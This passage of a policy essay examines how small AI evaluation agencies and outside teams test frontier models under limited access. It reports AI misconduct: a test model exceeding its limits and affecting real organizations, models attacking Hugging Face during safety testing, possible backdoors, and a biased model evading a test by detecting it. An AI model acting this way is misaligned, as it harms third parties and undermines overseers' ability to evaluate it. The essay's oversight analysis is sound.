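Vaintrob gives no example of a developer rigging a model's answers to a regulator, and a company that did so would risk a great deal if caught. It is easier to imagine a milder bias, in which a model might rate its developer's safety practices too favorably because its training data included many documents that present them well. An agency could test for this by giving the model the same safety case twice under different company names. Different verdicts would be a clear warning, but a biased model could still pass if it detected the test.

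The easiest way to reduce this dependence is to use a rival's model, which need not be much worse. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, relays UK AISI's finding that the two models were comparable at that task and notes that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But a rival has its own interest in the result, and all the developers may prefer a weak regulator. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because a developer such as Anthropic is unlikely to give an agency internal documents that the agency plans to send to OpenAI.

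Private hosting deals with that problem better. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT that American agencies could run in their existing Microsoft cloud environments. Depending on the contract, private hosting can keep an agency's questions and documents away from the developer and keep the model version fixed during an investigation. It doesn't help if the model itself is biased.

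An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives an agency the most control. The developer can't see the agency's questions, change the model or withdraw it. But the agency has to find its own hardware and accept a less capable model. According to independent assessments cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), leading Chinese systems, which include the strongest open-weight models, were about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that far behind would have a horizon between a fifth and a little over half as long as that of the best closed models.

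That is good enough for many jobs. Eight months before December 2026, the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested could already solve all of their hacking challenges. On some tasks there may be no gap. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes a test by the security company Forescout in which only Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, completed the more complex exploit.

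The security objection to Chinese models is harder to answer. Running one on an isolated computer stops it from sending data abroad, but it could still contain a backdoor that makes it write insecure code or overlook certain problems. Testing for backdoors is an open research problem, so an agency couldn't promise its government that a model had none. A developer that disliked a finding could also point out that the analysis came from a Chinese model, and many legislators would find that persuasive even if the finding was correct.

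An agency would probably do best with a mix of models. It could use the best closed models on public material, privately hosted models on confidential documents, and an open-weight model as a second reader where staff can verify its findings. Vaintrob also recommends separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and keeping qualified staff who can step in if an automated system fails.

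### Giving reasons that others can examine

A public agency generally has to explain its decisions, while a company can act on an analysis simply because it trusts it. American law requires agencies to give reasons and keep a record of their evidence. As *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* explains, courts that review the substance of a decision often ask whether the agency's judgment was plausible, not whether it was correct. CAISI has no power to compel companies, so it will probably rarely have to defend a finding in court. An agency that used a model's analysis to restrict a product or fine a company would face a harder test.

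Caputo proposes that agencies using AI keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. A court would then give weight to a decision if the agency had audited its system properly. An evaluation agency's dossier would contain the results of its known-answer tests and blind samples. One audit could support many findings, so the auditing work need not grow as fast as the agency's output.

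Some updates to a model would also require a new procedure, because they effectively change the rule the model applies. Evaluators have a similar problem. If a new reading model catches more cheating than the old one, a company whose product it examines can fairly complain that its score isn't comparable with earlier scores. Rereading a sample of old transcripts with the new model would show how much more it catches.

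Such requirements could easily become too heavy for a small agency. Caputo warns about accumulated procedure, citing a revision of one American air quality limit that took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and required a 200-page explanation. An agency with a few dozen staff couldn't go through a similar process each time a supplier updated its model. Publishing everything would also defeat the purpose of some tests, since developers could train their models to pass them. A court might have to examine those parts of the record in private.

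The agency also needs a person who can answer for the result. Prabhakar and colleagues say that when a model contributes to an important decision, the institution must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that this responsibility can't pass to a machine, however good its output, and that having a person formally involved isn't enough. Two of the novices in the study by Ma and colleagues handed in complete analyses but scored zero on understanding them, so even if they had signed a report, they couldn't have answered a company's questions about it.

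Findings that staff can reproduce are the easiest to defend. If a model discovers an exploit and an engineer repeats it, the agency can present the exploit as evidence and hardly needs to mention the model. But when a model reviews 4,800 transcripts and finds no problems, the agency's conclusion depends on the model's judgment, so the agency has to disclose how many transcripts people read, how many errors they found and how many more the model could have missed.

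## What small outside teams have found and what stopped them

Premise 6 is that an agency has, or can get, the models, data and authority its work needs. In 2026 several small teams studied frontier models with very different levels of access. One had a complete copy of the model it was testing, while another had only what companies and other evaluators had already published. Their results help show which limits more labor could remove and which only better access or legal authority could remove.

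### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models give the fairest test of whether labor alone is enough, because an agency can study them without anyone's permission. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, an American center with a few dozen staff, downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

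CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied lowered the model's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI then concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

This finding conflicts with Z.ai's own, which placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that developers couldn't train on it. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench (42 percent to 78), but by only 6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public (75 percent to 81). The two tests measure different skills, so the larger gap on PortBench doesn't prove that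 Z.ai trained on the public test. But an agency that relied on SWE-bench would have thought the two models were much closer.

The center also studied areas where Z.ai had published no results, including hacking and safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit. For this assessment, models graded many of the answers, and an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model under test.

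CAISI says it tested the safeguards only through prompts, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. It also thinks its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' partly because it allows fewer tokens. For PortBench it allowed one million "weighted" tokens, a measure that counts the model's output in full but text it rereads at 2 percent. That is about 27 million ordinary tokens, given the mix of tokens assumed in the earlier cost estimates. An agency can remove limits like these with more staff time and computing.

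Even this assessment relied on companies' cooperation. To measure how far GLM-5.2 trailed American frontier models, CAISI compared it with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their outer safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions. Without them, CAISI could still have contested Z.ai's claim about programming, but its comparison of hacking abilities would have been less reliable.

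Having a model's weights also doesn't give an outside team access to the company. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 in any way it liked, but it couldn't learn from the weights what stronger models Z.ai was using internally or how well Z.ai protected them.

### When the weights come later

Some open-weight models are released days or weeks before their weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American agencies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights.

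In that week, they found that Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

But UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. The agencies already had the other tests and the people to run them, so extra analysts would have made little difference until the weights were released.

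Such delays may become more common as open-weight models become more dangerous. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release the weights immediately. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3 that the American center posted after the weights were out. A two-week delay does an agency little harm, but if developers stop publishing the weights of their strongest models, the agency loses the one kind of frontier model it can study without asking permission.

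### Models the public cannot use

UK AISI has tested models that their developers withheld from the public. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, improved on earlier frontier models. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results for a newer version, tested by mid-May, which solved one network, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

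According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some people mistakenly argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. An outside team can test only the version a developer supplies. If the developer has a stronger one, the team's conclusion may be correct about the model it tested but still mislead the officials who read it.

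Regular access to new models lets an agency see a trend. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An agency that had tested only one of these models couldn't have noticed the acceleration from its own results.

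The most revealing tests used a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of UK AISI's 43 runs with this version, the model went beyond the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Safeguards that blocked hacking requests might well have hidden this behavior.

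UK AISI had needed Anthropic's permission to test the model, but because it ran the tests itself, it had the transcripts and could study them without asking the company. In October the agency and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on the same day. On this question, the agency clearly matched the developer.

### A company's internal evidence

Some claims in a risk report are more about the company than the model, such as whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with more access over time.

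In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked the danger of research speeding up greatly before AI could fully automate it. METR considered the argument inadequate and would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model was automating a major field.

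The October review of the next report, by Jurkovic and colleagues, had three contributors. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Their main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is likely to weaken as models become more capable.

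Jurkovic and colleagues came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they saw examples that the company had left out of the public version. Analysts with only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly, and adding more analysts would mainly have made an agency more confident in that mistake.

METR had far more private data for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Yet METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. Access to the company's files did not settle the question, though more labor might have ruled out some of the interpretations. An agency in that position can still match the developer's analysis by showing that nobody has good grounds for confidence.

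Model labor wouldn't help outside experts offer a better interpretation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### Working inside the company

In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have desks, company equipment and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it decides which details fall into the categories it may redact.

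The arrangement resembles the one Leicht proposed, except that Anthropic chose to allow it and no law requires Anthropic to continue it. It is small enough for an agency to copy at one company, but doing so at five would take 30 people, more than the 22 that CAISSI's appropriation would pay for by IFP's figures. Model labor could help, since two or three people with good models might search as many internal records as six without them.

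METR has also shown that a small organization can study several companies at once, though each company had to agree. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment covered a single month and examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue.

### Days instead of weeks

Most outside testers get much worse terms. In July 2026, some told Axios that developers were giving them far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Usage caps on their shared connections kept them from running more tests at once to make up for the lost time.

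Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that companies can refuse evaluators access. As a result, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may get less time with the next model. Cheap AI labor doesn't change that incentive, which affects private evaluators and any agency without the legal power to require access.

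Testing a model in the last days before its release may also be too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them for safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

Investigating an incident requires complete logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of its own cyber tests missed one of four incidents, which it found only in August. An outside team given only the transcripts from the first search would have confirmed the wrong count of three.

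### Public evidence alone

In June, a four-person team at Epoch AI published a review of Mythos Preview, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced a "leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The team combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so the team confirmed that part of Anthropic's claim from outside the company.

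It couldn't settle whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free model use to search their software, so the increase could have come from more searching as much as from a better model.

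The obvious experiment would compare how Mythos Preview and an older model search the same software for flaws on the same budget. A small team could run it, but only if it had access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had to rely on less controlled comparisons. In one, Mythos Preview examined the code of the curl project, which had already used several AI tools, and found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

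Much of the public evidence also came from organizations with private access. Epoch AI used scores from Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI, and read some of them off published charts. It left out UK AISI's "Cooling Tower" result for Mythos Preview because UK AISI had published how often the model finished the network but not how far it got on average. More analysis could not have recovered that average, but UK AISI could easily have supplied it.

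### The halt to the American center's reports

The American center's troubles in 2026 show that an agency can have findings but be unable to publish them. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had ordered the center to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models, and asked the administration to let it publish as much as possible.

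By then President Trump had made part of this work secret with an executive order signed on 2 June. The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials who need the results can still use them while they are secret, but outside experts can't check them for errors.

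The halt was never complete. NIST published the GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. But members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News ran an Associated Press report that the center was no longer publishing its research.

By early December NIST was listing the GLM-5.3 item, new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft on measuring uplift. The guidance and the draft use the name CAISSI, so both date from after the center's recent renaming. The center has evidently resumed publishing general guidance, and it has continued to report on Chinese models. But all the listed 2026 assessments of particular models are of Chinese ones, so there is no sign that the halt has ended for American models.

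This is a serious gap for an agency whose main job is to check American developers. More labor might let CAISI test every new American model, but if it couldn't publish the results, Congress and the public would still depend on METR, UK AISI and the companies' own accounts.

### Laws that would compel access

CAISSI still depends on the voluntary agreements described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September 2026 several companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is also voluntary, and according to ABC News the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

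The Frontier Act is before Congress, and a rival draft by Anthropic has leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than the bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that the draft would be better than no law because it would override so much state legislation. Anthropic also plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including their funding, access and independence. Although a company's proposal is an odd basis for its own oversight, the plan suggests that developers might accept a legal duty to let evaluators in.

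California has gone further than Congress, mainly on disclosure. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. They must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These disclosures give analysts more to read, but the law as signed doesn't entitle a state agency to run its own tests on a model.

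The British government set up UK AISI without statutory powers, so its tests of unreleased models depend on agreements with the developers. These agreements have given it better access than most outside testers have, but a new developer could refuse, or an existing one could change its terms.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can request a technical connection to a model or access to its source code, and it can fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. Cheap model labor would probably help the Commission's AI Office more than any other agency, because the office can legally obtain evidence but has too few specialists to examine it.

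### How far labor can stretch poor access

Scarce labor may explain part of what these teams could not do in short testing periods, and cheap AI labor could let them do more with the same access. If models repaired broken tasks overnight and read each transcript as it arrived, METR might finish in three or four days instead of its usual one to two weeks.

An agency can also do most of its work before the period begins. It can have models write new tasks, solve them by the intended route and rehearse the whole evaluation on an older model. UK AISI and CAISI could say something useful about Kimi K3 within a week because they already had the tests and comparable scores for other models.

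A usage cap removes much of this advantage. The cyber test described earlier, with 780 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, could use 39 billion tokens. If a developer allowed an agency one million tokens a minute and counted every token toward that limit, the full test would take 27 days. If four testers shared the connection equally, it would take more than three months. Models could help the agency choose which attempts to drop, but with fewer attempts the agency would have weaker grounds for saying that the tested model couldn't do something.

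AI labor would also help agencies do more with public evidence. Models could update an index like Epoch AI's whenever a new score appeared, and compare every statement in a risk report with the company's earlier ones. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer suggests that such checks would find mistakes. They would be less useful for claims about evidence that companies don't publish, as with Anthropic's monitoring.

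The table estimates what more labor would have added in each case if access had stayed the same.

| Case | Access | Main limit | Gain from more labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Full weights | Computing, range of tests | Large |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Hosted model for a week | Hosting setup | Small until the weights came out |
| UK AISI on the Mythos models | Restricted models by agreement | Which versions Anthropic supplied | Moderate |
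| METR's October review | Internal risk report only | No wider internal records | Moderate for the argument, small for the monitoring |
| METR's November assessment | Extensive private data | Ambiguous evidence, redactions | Moderate |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | Public evidence | No controlled comparison | Faster, but hardly more certain |

Cheap AI labor is most valuable where an agency has more evidence than its staff can read. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best example. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A small agency that could pay for the model labor could direct a similar search, but it would need the legal right to search the company's records and a way to confirm that they were complete.
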